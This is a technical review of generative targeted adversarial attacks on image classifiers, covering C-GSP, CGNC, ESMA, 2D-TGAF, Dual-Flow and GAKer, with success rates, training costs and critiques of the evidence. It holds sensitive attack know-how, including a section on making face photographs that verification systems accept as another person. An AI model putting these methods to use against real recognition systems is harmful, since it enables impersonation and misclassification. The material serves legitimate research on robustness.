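C-GSP also smooths the perturbation by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. CD-AP can do this too, but only after training, when the generator has already learned fine patterns that smoothing damages. In the tests below, smoothing reduced CD-AP's average transfer from Inception-v3 from 45.1% to 22.6%. Yang and colleagues' adaptive Gaussian smoothing applies the same filter during training, so the generator learns patterns that survive it. The aim is to fool networks trained to resist adversarial examples, where this gained 24 to 33 percentage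 points over smoothing afterwards. (The formula in their appendix places the original image inside the tanh, which must be a misprint, because the output would then be almost black.)

### Results with eight targets

Yang and colleagues tested C-GSP on 1,000 images and eight target classes. They took the classes from *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020). The table gives the average success rate on six undefended victims with a budget of 16/255.

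| Surrogate | Logit attack, per image | CD-AP, eight generators | C-GSP, one generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 3.2% | 45.1% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.9% | 40.7% | 47.0% |

One C-GSP generator did better than eight CD-AP generators with either surrogate. On the surrogates themselves, it did slightly worse, at about 93% compared with 94% to 97% for CD-AP.

C-GSP's six-point lead in transfer may have little to do with sharing a generator. When Yang and colleagues changed only CD-AP's projection, from clipping to tanh, its single-target transfer from Inception-v3 rose by 4.4 to 12.9 percentage points on five victim models, which could account for the whole lead. Even if it does, the results would still mean that eight classes can share a generator without much loss.

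C-GSP's lead over TTP is less certain. In Yang and colleagues' own test with Inception-v3, TTP averaged 46.0% using eight generators, and they call the two methods comparable. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) lists much lower scores for C-GSP on two of the six victim models.

### More targets per generator

Yang and colleagues then trained generators for 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 targets. The success rate did not fall much for moderate numbers of targets but tended to fall with more. They attribute the fall to the limited capacity of a single generator.

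Their charts show success rates on Inception-v3 and VGG-16 on a scale that starts at 70%. The transfer success rate from Inception-v3 to VGG-16 was only 45% with eight targets, so the charts probably show white-box attacks. If so, capacity is a doubtful explanation, because a single MAN network reached random targets among all 1,000 classes 98% of the time in white-box tests, though with a different perturbation limit.

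Training time could also explain the fall. When each training image is paired with one random target, a generator with 200 targets is trained on each class a twentieth as often as a generator with ten, unless it trains 20 times as long. An experiment that used the same number of training images per class, regardless of how many targets the generator has, would distinguish between the two explanations.

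How the generator receives the target class also matters. Fang and colleagues compared C-GSP with CGNC, a similar generator that receives a text embedding of the target's name. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, CGNC's success rate fell more gradually than C-GSP's as they added targets. They estimate that five CGNC generators with 200 classes each perform about as well as 20 C-GSP generators with 50 each, so 50 classes is not a fixed limit for one generator. CGNC also has extra layers, so the text embedding may not account for all of the improvement.

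### Choosing which classes share a generator

Once the classes are spread over several generators, someone has to decide which ones go together. Yang and colleagues wanted each group to contain classes that are as different as possible. To measure similarity, they used the surrogate's last layer, which computes the logit of class c as

z_c = d_c·h(x) + b_c.

Here h(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image, and d_c is the list of weights for class c. If two classes have similar weights, the same features raise both logits, so a perturbation towards one class tends to raise the other's logit too.

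They converted the distances between these lists into similarities with a radial basis function,

L_ij = exp(−‖d_i − d_j‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. For 1,000 classes, this gives a table L with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

The groups come from a k-determinantal point process, or k-DPP, a method of drawing a random set of k items that favours variety. Kulesza and Taskar (2011), in *k-DPPs*, developed it for tasks such as choosing ten varied pictures to show for an image search. The probability of drawing a set S is

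P(S) = det(L_S) / (the sum of det(L_S′) over all sets S′ of size k),

where L_S is the part of the table that covers only the classes in S.

For two classes with similarity s, L_S has ones on its diagonal and s elsewhere, so its determinant is 1 − s². The determinant is 0.19 when s = 0.9 and 0.99 when s = 0.1, so the less similar pair is about five times as likely to be drawn.

The preference for varied sets is much stronger when the sets are larger. If every pair in a set of k classes has the same similarity s, the determinant is (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹(1 + (k − 1)s). For three classes, a set with similarity 0.1 is about 35 times as likely as one with similarity 0.9. For 50 classes, a set with similarity 0.1 is about 175 times as likely as one with similarity 0.2.

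There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 classes from 1,000, far too many to calculate a determinant for each. Kulesza and Taskar's algorithm instead uses the eigenvectors of L, which are independent directions that together describe the whole table. It first selects k eigenvectors at random, favouring those with large eigenvalues. It then picks one class at a time, removing that class's direction from the remaining space after each pick. This lowers the chance of picking similar classes, because they lie mostly along the same direction. Once the eigenvectors are known, the computation is proportional to the number of classes times k², which is negligible next to training a generator.

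Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure until every class belonged to a group. The first group is drawn from all 1,000 classes, but the last consists of whatever is left. Some similar classes must also end up together. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so any division into 20 equal groups puts an average of 6.5 canines in each. A random partition would usually put between four and nine in a group, so a k-DPP can't improve on it much, at least for canines.

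### Do similar classes interfere with one another?

To test the idea, Yang and colleagues trained one generator on ten similar classes and another on ten varied classes. The generator trained on similar classes had a smaller drop in loss, and its perturbations transferred less well. Yang and colleagues attribute this to mutual influence among the target classes.

A generator that covers two breeds of terrier may have to learn to vary small details according to the label, because most of what makes an image look like one breed to the surrogate also makes it look like the other. If the classes were a terrier and a viaduct, the generator could use entirely different patterns for each.

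But similar classes might be hard targets even for separate generators. A perturbation aimed at one terrier may cause the victim to output another, whether or not the two targets share a network. The two groups also contained different classes, so some of the gap may come from the particular targets. It would be more informative to compare the same class's success rate when it is trained with similar classes and when it is trained with varied ones. Yang and colleagues also compared the varied group only with a deliberately similar one. The experiment is a good reason not to put all the terriers together, but it doesn't show how much the k-DPP improves on random grouping.

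### The 1,000-class test

For the full range of classes, Yang and colleagues used the images and assigned targets from the NeurIPS 2017 competition. They trained 20 generators on Inception-v3, each for 50 classes, and passed each image through the generator that covered its target. The best per-image result in each row of the table comes from either the logit attack or an attack that combines momentum with random resizing and brightness scaling.

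| Victim | Best per-image attack, 1,000 classes | C-GSP, 1,000 classes, 20 generators | C-GSP, eight classes, one generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 4.7% | 35.9% | 66.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 4.1% | 37.4% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.7% | 25.0% | 41.6% |
| DenseNet-201 | 2.4% | 26.8% | 46.4% |
| GoogleNet | 1.8% | 22.9% | 40.0% |
| VGG-16 | 1.1% | 26.6% | 45.0% |

C-GSP averaged 29.1% over the six victims, more than ten times the average of any per-image attack in the test. The comparison somewhat favors C-GSP, because Inception-v3 is an unusually poor surrogate for per-image attacks.

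C-GSP's average was 22 percentage points lower than in the eight-class test, possibly because each generator had 50 targets instead of eight. But the targets were also different. Per-image attacks have no shared network, so their decline gives a rough idea of how much harder the new targets were. The logit attack's average fell by 38%, from 3.2% to 2.0%, while C-GSP's fell by 43%. This suggests that harder targets account for much of C-GSP's decline, though the logit figures depend on few successes.

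The test included no single-target generators, so it doesn't measure how much transfer C-GSP loses by putting 50 classes in one generator. It also used only about one image per target class, too few to tell whether attacks succeed some of the time for most classes, or nearly always for a minority and never for the rest.

Dividing the classes reduces the number of networks, but it may not reduce training time by as much. Yang and colleagues don't say how long they trained their generators. Fang and colleagues trained CGNC for ten passes through the ImageNet training set, or about 12.8 million images. If C-GSP needs the same, each generator would take about 8.6 days at the earlier estimate of 58 milliseconds per image, and all 20 would take about 170 days. That is far less than the 3.7 years estimated for 1,000 TTP generators on their full schedule, but more than the 67 days for TTP with a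 single pass.

On the same assumption, each class in a group of 50 would get about 256,000 training images, compared with about 9,000 in MAN. C-GSP's better transfer may therefore be partly due to longer training for each class, in addition to the smaller groups and the tanh projection.

### A pattern of the target class

Yang and colleagues think C-GSP transfers well because its perturbations contain a pattern that networks classify as the target class, whatever photograph it is added to. The "SP" in the name stands for "semantic pattern".

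Zhang and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for universal perturbations. They compared a network's logits for each of two inputs with its logits for their sum, using the Pearson correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together and 0 when they have no linear relationship. When they added pairs of photographs, VGG-19 sometimes gave the sum the same label as one of the two. In 96% of these cases, that photograph's logits also correlated more strongly with the sum's logits than the other photograph's did.

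Zhang and colleagues then added a universal pattern for "sea lion" to a photograph. The logits for the combined image correlated strongly with those for the pattern alone and hardly at all with those for the photograph alone. The researchers concluded that the pattern contained the features and the photograph acted like noise. A perturbation optimised for a single image, by contrast, acted like noise by itself and produced the target class only when added to that image.

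C-GSP's perturbations depend on the image, so they could have behaved either way. To find out, Yang and colleagues gave classifiers the perturbations without the photographs, rescaled from between −16 and 16 to the full brightness range of 0 to 255. This turns unchanged pixels mid-grey and multiplies the contrast by about eight. They made 1,000 such images with a generator trained on Inception-v3. The average probability of the target class was 0.46 on DenseNet-201, 0.44 on Inception-v4 and 0.35 on ResNet-152. For perturbations from the ten-step momentum attack, it was below 0.01.

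In the published example, the target was "viaduct". The classifier's other top predictions included "castle" and "steel arch bridge" for C-GSP's pattern, and "binder", "envelope" and "dishwasher" for the momentum attack's. Yang and colleagues also compared the logits for a perturbed photograph with those for the stretched perturbation alone, and found a correlation of 0.97 for C-GSP and −0.11 for the momentum attack.

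These results are good evidence that C-GSP's perturbations contain recognisable features of the target class. The generator learned those features from the surrogate rather than from photographs of the target. When Yang and colleagues trained it on MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs, or on pages from comic books, it produced similar-looking patterns. Transfer to DenseNet-201 fell from 79.9% with ImageNet to 70.3% with MS-COCO and 60.4% with comics. Yang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety helps, but ImageNet is also at least 14 times as large as either of the other sets. Training on random noise gave poor results even in white-box attacks, probably because noise contains no objects, so the generator never learns to overpower the features of a real photograph.

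It is less clear that the pattern causes the transfer. If it were the main cause, the networks that recognise the pattern best should also be the easiest to fool. DenseNet-201 was the most confident of the three about the isolated patterns, yet in the eight-class test it was much harder to fool than Inception-v4. Three networks are too few to settle this, and the stretched patterns have far more contrast than the ones the networks receive in an attack.

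In their "sea lion" test, Yang and colleagues compared a C-GSP generator trained for that class alone with Zhang and colleagues' universal pattern. The two did about equally well in a white-box attack on VGG-16. When both were trained against ResNet-152 and tested on VGG-16, the universal pattern succeeded on 1.6% of images and C-GSP on 29.8%. Both methods produce features of the target class, which suggests that C-GSP's better transfer comes from adapting to each image or from some difference in training.

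If C-GSP depends on a recognisable pattern, a smaller budget should weaken it more than it weakens a per-image attack, because there is less room for the pattern. When Yang and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255, C-GSP's success rate on ResNet-152 fell by two thirds, from 49.6% to 16.3%, while the logit attack's fell by a third, from 1.2% to 0.8%. On VGG-16, however, the logit attack lost more of its successes (52%) than C-GSP did (42%).

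The momentum attack also represents per-image methods poorly, since it almost never transferred in these tests. Zhao and colleagues made universal patterns by running the logit attack on a grey image, which shows that per-image optimisation can produce class patterns too. Fang and colleagues repeated the stretching test to compare two generators, and their results support the explanation better. Three other networks were more confident about CGNC's patterns than about C-GSP's, and CGNC also transferred better.

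All the classifiers in these tests were trained on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues suggest that the classifiers respond to the same pattern because they learned similar features of each class from the same photographs. A network trained on different images might not respond to it.

### Faces instead of classes

Yang and colleagues also tried C-GSP on face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Such a system turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts the pair if the distance between the lists is below a threshold. The attacker wants to change a photograph of one person so that the system accepts it as another. A target identity takes the place of a target class, and the generator minimises the average of

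‖F(x + G(x, c)) − F(x_c)‖²,

where F is the surrogate's list of numbers for a face and x_c is a photograph of target person c.

The surrogate was a network called ArcFace, and the training images showed 1,000 people from the CASIA-WebFace collection. Yang and colleagues tested on 1,000 faces from another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, with either one or five target people. The per-image attack in the table uses momentum and input diversity.

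| Victim | Per-image, one target | C-GSP, one target | Per-image, five targets | C-GSP, five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 38.8% | 65.2% | 36.1% | 66.8% |
| CosFace | 21.2% | 56.2% | 16.4% | 49.1% |
| SphereFace | 27.4% | 52.2% | 24.4% | 47.9% |
| MobileFace | 44.3% | 83.5% | 31.9% | 67.8% |

C-GSP's success rate was lower with five targets against three of the four victim models. The per-image attack also did worse with five targets, although it optimises every image separately, so the additional people were probably harder to impersonate.

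The per-image attack succeeded far more often here than on ImageNet, where its success rate was usually below 5%. Verification is easier to attack in one respect, because the altered face only has to come close enough to the target person, whereas an ImageNet classifier must score the target class above 999 others. Five targets are too few to show how well C-GSP would work against a system with thousands of enrolled people.

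## 2023 to 2026: text conditions and stronger generators

The one-hot vectors in MAN and C-GSP contain no information about what a class looks like. They are also all equally far apart, so the vectors for two breeds of terrier differ as much as those for a terrier and a viaduct. From 2023, researchers gave the generator better class vectors, and later they used networks that others had already trained on pictures and text.

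### ESMA: aiming at easy images

Gao, Qi and colleagues argue in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability* (2023) that a perturbation should move an image towards regions where images of the target class lie close together. They argue that networks trained on the same data agree most in these dense regions, so several networks should give the moved image the target label. In a small demonstration with 200 points in two dimensions, three different networks agreed more where the points were dense.

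They also prove a bound on the disagreement. Let ρ be the number of images of a class within distance r of a given image, divided by the volume of that neighbourhood. With K classes and d input values, the average probabilities that two networks assign there differ by at most about

√(K·d^(d/2) / (ρ·(2r)^d)),

plus any difference on the training images themselves. (This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.) The bound falls as the density rises, but it is far too loose for photographs. For ten classes, 1,300 images in the neighbourhood and only 20 input values, it is already about 44, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee weakens as the number of input values grows.

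Measuring density directly is impractical for images, so ESMA (Easy Sample Matching Attack) selects easy images, which are those with a low loss. The reasoning is that training reduces the loss faster in dense regions, so if training stops early, the images with the lowest loss should mostly come from there. ESMA ranks each class's images by their loss and by the size of the loss gradient, and keeps those that are low on both as anchors.

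Gao and colleagues tested the anchors on CIFAR-10 with per-image attacks that matched the surrogate's output for the perturbed image to its output for an anchor. Easy anchors raised transfer by one to three percentage points compared with random images of the target class. The gain over ordinary cross-entropy was less than one point in all 18 combinations of attack, surrogate and victim.

There is also little evidence that ESMA moves images into dense regions. Of 450 test images, 268 were in the upper half of the density scale before the attack at the usual budget of 16/255, and 283 were afterwards. The success rates below need further explanation.

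Part of it may be the class vectors. ESMA learns one for each class before it trains the generator. For every class j, it averages the surrogate's outputs over that class's images to get μⱼ, and then adjusts the class vectors eⱼ until the distances and cosine similarities between them resemble those between the averages. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, as in TTP's neighbourhood loss. Two classes with similar outputs on the surrogate thus start with related vectors. ESMA then freezes the vectors and trains the generator to minimise the average of

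D(f(x′), f(a)),

where f gives the surrogate's outputs, a is an anchor from the target class, and D is a distance that squares small differences but not large ones. Without the pre-trained vectors, Gao and colleagues found much lower transfer throughout training. Choosing easy anchors instead of random ones also helped.

They trained and tested on ten ImageNet classes. The table gives average success rates on seven victims, including a vision transformer.

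| Surrogate | Logit attack, per image | C-GSP | TTP, ten generators | ESMA, one generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 43.1% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.8% | 41.2% | 45.1% | 50.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.3% | 30.2% | 34.7% | 38.9% |
| VGG19-BN | 11.3% | 15.5% | 17.2% | 20.3% |

ESMA did best with every surrogate, but its training set had only 13,000 images, and C-GSP may need more. When Fang and colleagues trained C-GSP on a quarter of ImageNet, it averaged 25.7% on their victim models, compared with 40.5% when trained on the full training set.

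ESMA has 4.40 million parameters, compared with 78.4 million for ten TTP generators, but the saving in training time is much smaller. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ESMA took 23 hours to train and the ten TTP generators took 26. Gao and colleagues report that ESMA took 78.4% of TTP's time on average, though the four pairs of times they list give about 82%. ESMA made 300 passes through the training images, and TTP made 30 for each of its ten generators, so both made the same number of passes, not counting TTP's altered copies of the images. If each additional class needed as much training, ESMA would take about 95 days to cover all 1,000 classes on the same graphics processor.

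### CGNC: describing the target in words

CGNC, which Fang and colleagues published in 2024, specifies the target class with text, so it needs no pictures of that class. It inserts the class name into the phrase "a photo of a {class}" and passes this to CLIP's text encoder, which returns an embedding of 512 numbers. CLIP gives matching texts and images similar embeddings, so the text embedding should contain some information about what the class looks like.

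A small network that Fang and colleagues call a purifier reduces the 512 numbers to 16. CGNC adds these 16 numbers to the photograph's feature maps in the same way as C-GSP, but does so at each stage as the encoder shrinks the maps, rather than only once.

The decoder also receives the full embedding e, through two cross-attention layers. With z standing for the decoder's current features, each layer computes

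softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q = zW_q, K = eW_k and V = eW_v.

The W matrices contain learned weights, and d is here the number of entries in each vector being compared. In many uses of cross-attention, the text supplies a separate vector for each word, and each part of the image gives most weight to the words that match it. CGNC uses one vector for the whole phrase. If each image attends only to its own phrase, the softmax has a single entry, which always equals 1, so the layer outputs eW_v whatever the image contains. The layer then acts as another bias that depends on the class, much like the label in MANc.

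Training minimises cross-entropy for each photograph and for an altered copy of it. On all 50,000 validation images, with the usual eight target classes and six victim models, CGNC averaged 54.1% targeted success with Inception-v3 as the source model and 58.8% with ResNet-152. C-GSP averaged 44.3% and 39.2% with the same two source models, but published figures for C-GSP differ, so the size of CGNC's lead depends on which are used.

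Fang and colleagues tested what the text contributes by replacing it with one-hot labels and removing parts of the network. In the table, the surrogate is ResNet-152 and the victims are VGG-16, GoogleNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201.

| Version of CGNC | Success on VGG-16 | Average of four victims |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot label, no cross-attention | 56.55% | 57.4% |
| Text, no cross-attention | 56.64% | 59.2% |
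| One-hot label, with cross-attention | 50.55% | 54.7% |
| Text, with cross-attention (full CGNC) | 63.36% | 65.4% |
| Full CGNC without the reduction to 16 numbers | 49.84% | 53.2% |
| Full CGNC without fusion in the encoder | 56.85% | 61.5% |

Replacing the label with text raised the success rate on VGG-16 by almost 13 percentage points when the network had cross-attention, but by only 0.09 points when it didn't. Adding cross-attention while keeping one-hot labels lowered the success rate. The improvement therefore depends on combining text with cross-attention. How the text enters the network also matters, since feeding all 512 numbers into the encoder gave a lower average than using one-hot labels.

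With eight fixed targets, text can't let a generator do anything it couldn't do with one-hot labels, because a linear layer can turn eight one-hot vectors into any eight lists of numbers, including CLIP's embeddings. The text must therefore help by making a good solution easier to find in training. Some of the differences may be chance, because the tables give only one figure for each version. None of these versions removes the altered copies of the training images. Those copies greatly improved TTP and may account for part of CGNC's lead over C-GSP.

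Related embeddings should be more useful when there are hundreds of classes, because what the generator learns for one terrier breed could help with another. This may be why CGNC handles many targets better than C-GSP. It led by 14.7 points with 200 targets and ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Fang and colleagues estimate that five CGNC generators could replace 20 of C-GSP's, but they give no success rate for the full set of 1,000 classes to support this. The five would take about 86 days to train, half the estimate for C-GSP. This figure counts the altered copies and assumes ten passes through ImageNet per generator at the earlier estimate of 58 milliseconds per image.

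### Masked fine-tuning

An attacker who cares about only a few classes can fine-tune a trained CGNC generator for each one, fixing the text to that class and training for five more passes through the same unlabelled photographs. This sometimes makes transfer worse. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the success rate for three of the eight targets, in one case from 51.0% to 45.8%.

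Fang and colleagues attribute this to perturbations that concentrate on particular regions of the image. Their solution is to erase random patches of the perturbation δ during fine-tuning:

x′ = x + M·δ,

where M is 0 in the erased patches and 1 elsewhere. They set the mask ratio to 0.2. Because the generator can't predict which patches will disappear, it has to spread features of the target over the whole image.

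| Average on six victims | CGNC | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 surrogate | 52.8% | 60.5% | 70.0% |
| ResNet-152 surrogate | 58.4% | 62.4% | 68.8% |

The masks improved on ordinary fine-tuning for every target with both surrogates, but for one target the original CGNC generator still did slightly better. The best earlier single-target generator in the comparison, DGTA-PI, averaged 52.8% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 65.4% with ResNet-152.

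Fine-tuning CGNC for eight targets takes less training than building eight single-target generators only if those generators also train on the whole ImageNet training set. Fang and colleagues say that fine-tuning saves more than 100 passes. CGNC needs 50 passes, ten for the shared generator and five for each target, whereas eight TTP generators need 20 each, or 160 in total. But CGNC's passes are longer. Each covers the whole ImageNet training set, so 50 passes come to about 64 million images, before counting the altered copies. Naseer and colleagues' schedule for eight TTP generators comes to 16 million, including the altered copies.

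Masked fine-tuning also brings back the long training time of separate generators. At 58 milliseconds per image, five passes over the training data for each of 1,000 classes would take about 12 years.

### A condition that resembles a picture

*Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* argues that a single list of numbers omits where the parts of an object belong. When the target was "barometer", for instance, the perturbations from C-GSP and CGNC lacked a pointer and scale markings. The paper's method, 2D-TGAF, takes its condition from Stable Diffusion 2, which generates pictures from text. Stable Diffusion 2 is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images step by step and can then turn pure noise into a new picture.

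2D-TGAF gives Stable Diffusion the name of the target class and uses the model's compressed version of the resulting picture as its condition. This condition consists of four 64-by-64 maps, or 16,384 numbers, compared with the 16 that CGNC adds in its encoder. The generator combines the maps with the photograph's features through convolution and attention. Because the maps have a width and height, the attention layers can match different parts of the photograph to different parts of the condition. The method also masks the perturbation with blocks of varying size throughout training, not only during fine-tuning.

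On the eight-class test, with six victims and a budget of 16/255, 2D-TGAF had an average success rate of 68.9% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 64.3% with ResNet-152. When CGNC's text embedding replaced the richer maps and the rest of the method stayed the same, the averages fell to 62.7% and 59.9%.

The masks mattered at least as much. Replacing them with CGNC's masking lowered the average to 59.7% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Removing masks altogether lowered it to 60.0% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Much of the gain that seems to come from a better description of the target therefore comes from better training. Even with CGNC's text embedding, 2D-TGAF led CGNC by ten points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but by less than two with ResNet-152.

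### Dual-Flow: an image generator as the attacker

*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion as the attack generator. It treats the model as a flow, a rule that gives every image a direction of movement at each time t. Following the flow forwards gradually turns a photograph into noise, and reversing it turns noise into a picture.

Dual-Flow goes only a quarter of the way, from t = 0 to t = 0.25, in six steps of length h:

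x(t + h) = x(t) + h·v(x(t), t, ∅).

Here v is the original flow, and ∅ means that it receives no text. The result is a noisier version of the photograph that still has the same layout. Dual-Flow then returns in six steps with a second flow, u, which receives the text embedding c of the target:

x(t − h) = x(t) − h·u(x(t), t, c).

If u were the same as v, the return would roughly recover the original photograph. Training changes u so that the return instead produces an image with features of the target class. Finally, Dual-Flow clips every value to within 16/255 of the original. Neither flow uses the surrogate or the victim during the attack.

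To train fewer numbers when changing u, Chen and colleagues use LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two narrow matrices, here of width 16. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that means training 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

Training the return flow is difficult because its early steps determine which images the later steps receive. Chen and colleagues' cascading training follows the path in order. At each step, it estimates the end of the path in a single jump,

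x̂ = x(t) − t·u(x(t), t, c),

clips x̂ to the budget and computes the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for the target. It updates u immediately and continues from the next point on the path. Six steps therefore give six updates, each on an image that the flow actually produced. Values outside the budget contribute no gradient, so the flow gets no credit for changes that clipping would remove.

The order of training makes a large difference. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, cascading training averaged 70.8% on the six victim models. A version that added random noise at the start of the return path reached at most 46.0%, and one that trained at random points reached at most 33.0%. When Chen and colleagues penalised departures from the original flow, the average fell to 56.1%.

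The next table lists the eight-class results. All use the same six undefended victims and a budget of 16/255. The C-GSP figures come from Yang and colleagues.

| Method | Condition | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | One-hot label | 51.1% | 47.0% |
| CGNC | Text embedding | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| 2D-TGAF | Maps from Stable Diffusion | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| Dual-Flow | Text embedding | 74.0% | 70.8% |
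| CGNC, fine-tuned for each class | Text embedding, fixed | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Dual-Flow, fine-tuned for each class | Text embedding, fixed | 76.8% | 73.2% |

Dual-Flow with one shared network did better than CGNC with eight fine-tuned networks. Dual-Flow's own fine-tuning, which also uses masks, added less than three points, so eight targets can share one network with little loss. But on the surrogates, Dual-Flow succeeded 90% to 92% of the time, compared with about 96% for CGNC. Dual-Flow's perturbations fit the surrogate less closely and transfer better.

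Dual-Flow's lead over CGNC also varies by victim model. When attacks were transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152, Dual-Flow reached 77.1% and CGNC 42.5%. From ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, both reached about 86%.

Chen and colleagues don't report training time, memory use or attack speed. Their settings imply at most 400,000 training images (50,000 steps with eight images each), compared with 12.8 million for CGNC. However, each image needs six passes through one version of Stable Diffusion, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, and six through another. An attack needs the same 12 passes, whereas CGNC needs one pass through a much smaller network. Without timings, it isn't clear which method takes less computing to train, but Dual-Flow almost certainly takes more for each attack. Training Stable Diffusion itself took additional computing, but the attacker doesn't have to repeat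 that.

### Condition, size or pretrained knowledge?

Dual-Flow used the same kind of text condition as CGNC, so the condition alone can't explain its 21-point lead from Inception-v3. The two methods differ in architecture, size, training method and the knowledge they start with, and the comparison can't show which of these matters most.

A larger network does not guarantee better transfer. ESMA has fewer parameters than a single TTP generator but outperformed ten of them. In CGNC, adding cross-attention layers made the network larger but lowered its success when the condition was a one-hot label. Size could still help at the scale of Stable Diffusion, but measuring its effect would require training networks of different sizes with the same condition, data and number of updates.

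Pretrained knowledge can enter through the condition, as in CGNC and 2D-TGAF, or through the generator's weights, as in Dual-Flow. CGNC seems to use little of the information in CLIP's embeddings. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that CGNC failed on target classes missing from its training, although CLIP can produce an embedding for almost any phrase. A generator that had learned how these embeddings relate to appearance should have had some success with new ones. CGNC may use the text embeddings mostly as class labels, with similar vectors for similar classes.

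Dual-Flow relies on its pretrained knowledge more visibly. Before clipping, its images look much like the target class but keep the layout and colours of the original photograph. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, these unclipped images scored between 88% and 97% for the target on the six victim models. Dual-Flow's perturbations also contain more of the target than CGNC's when stretched to full contrast and shown without the photograph. On Inception-v4, they scored 81.2% for the target, compared with 19.2% for CGNC's.

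Some of this ability must come from Stable Diffusion, which could already draw the target classes before Chen and colleagues trained it against a surrogate. A simple control would be to run the return path with the original flow and the target's name, clip the result and test it on the same victims. The success rate would measure what the pretrained model achieves without adversarial training, but the paper doesn't include this test.

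It is also unknown how well the newer generators handle many classes. The published results for 2D-TGAF and Dual-Flow cover only eight targets, whereas Fang and colleagues tested CGNC with up to 200. Stable Diffusion can draw far more than 1,000 kinds of object, but Dual-Flow's small correction would have to steer the model towards every target. With 1,000 classes, the same training schedule would provide at most 400 images per class instead of 50,000.

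## 2024 to 2026: aiming at classes the generator was never trained on

A generator such as C-GSP can only target classes it was trained on. Its one-hot vector selects a separate set of learned weights for each class, and the weights for a class that never appears in training keep their random starting values. If that class is the target, the generator receives numbers unrelated to it. A network can process a picture of an unfamiliar object in the same way as any other picture, so from 2024 researchers tried giving the generator an image of the target class instead of a one-hot vector.

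### GAKer

*Any Target Can be Offense* introduced GAKer, which takes the photograph x and an image x_t of the target. It first passes x_t through a frozen feature extractor F, which is the surrogate without its final classification layer. F outputs a list of features instead of a score for each class.

The generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it, with links that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Two small linear layers transform the target's list of features, and a further layer adjusts the list's length to fit each residual block of the U-Net. Each block then combines the list with the photograph's features. The generator outputs a complete image x′, and GAKer clips every pixel value to within 16/255 of the original.

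Training minimises the average of

D(F(x′), F(x_t)) + α·D(F(x′ − x), F(x_t)), where D(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b) is the cosine distance.

The first term makes the perturbed image resemble the target image to the surrogate. The second does the same for the perturbation alone, with a weight α of 0.5. Yang and colleagues had found that C-GSP's perturbations look like the target class without the photograph added, and GAKer trains for this property directly. Neither term uses a class label, so the same loss works for any target image.

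GAKer was trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with 325 target images each, and tested with the other 800 classes as targets. The table gives the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Victim | C-GSP, unknown classes | GAKer, unknown classes | C-GSP, known classes | GAKer, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, white-box | 0.05% | 41.69% | 87.06% | 96.61% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.14% | 23.05% | 55.68% | 83.36% |
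| VGG-19 | 0.15% | 26.02% | 52.09% | 82.20% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.06% | 23.80% | 64.59% | 81.95% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.04% | 5.85% | 24.09% | 34.27% |

The paper's text gives 41.69% as the success rate on VGG-19, but its table shows that this is the white-box rate. C-GSP's rates for unknown classes are close to the 0.1% expected from uniform guessing, as they should be for a generator that receives random numbers. GAKer's rates are hundreds of times higher, so it uses the target image.

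### The gap between known and unknown classes

GAKer's white-box success rate is 55 percentage points lower for unknown target classes than for known ones. The generator probably fails to find many perturbations that exist, since per-image attacks reach almost any target on an undefended network. Transfer can't explain this drop, because the victim is the surrogate itself, but it does increase the relative loss. On ResNet-152, GAKer's success rate for unknown classes is 28% of its rate for known classes, compared with 43% on the surrogate.

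Part of the gap may come from the target images. For a known class, the test used the training image with the lowest classification loss, the one that shows the class most clearly to a classifier. For an unknown class, it drew at random from ten validation images with fairly low losses, meant to represent the choices of an attacker who picks clear, unobstructed pictures. But ranking pictures by loss requires a classifier already trained on the class, and an attacker may not have one for a class that is really new.

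Success rates also vary widely between classes. According to *Any Target Can be Offense*, the rate is above 50% for most of the 800 unknown classes, but some are very hard to reach. If these are white-box rates, the remaining classes must average less than 34% for the overall average to be 41.69%.

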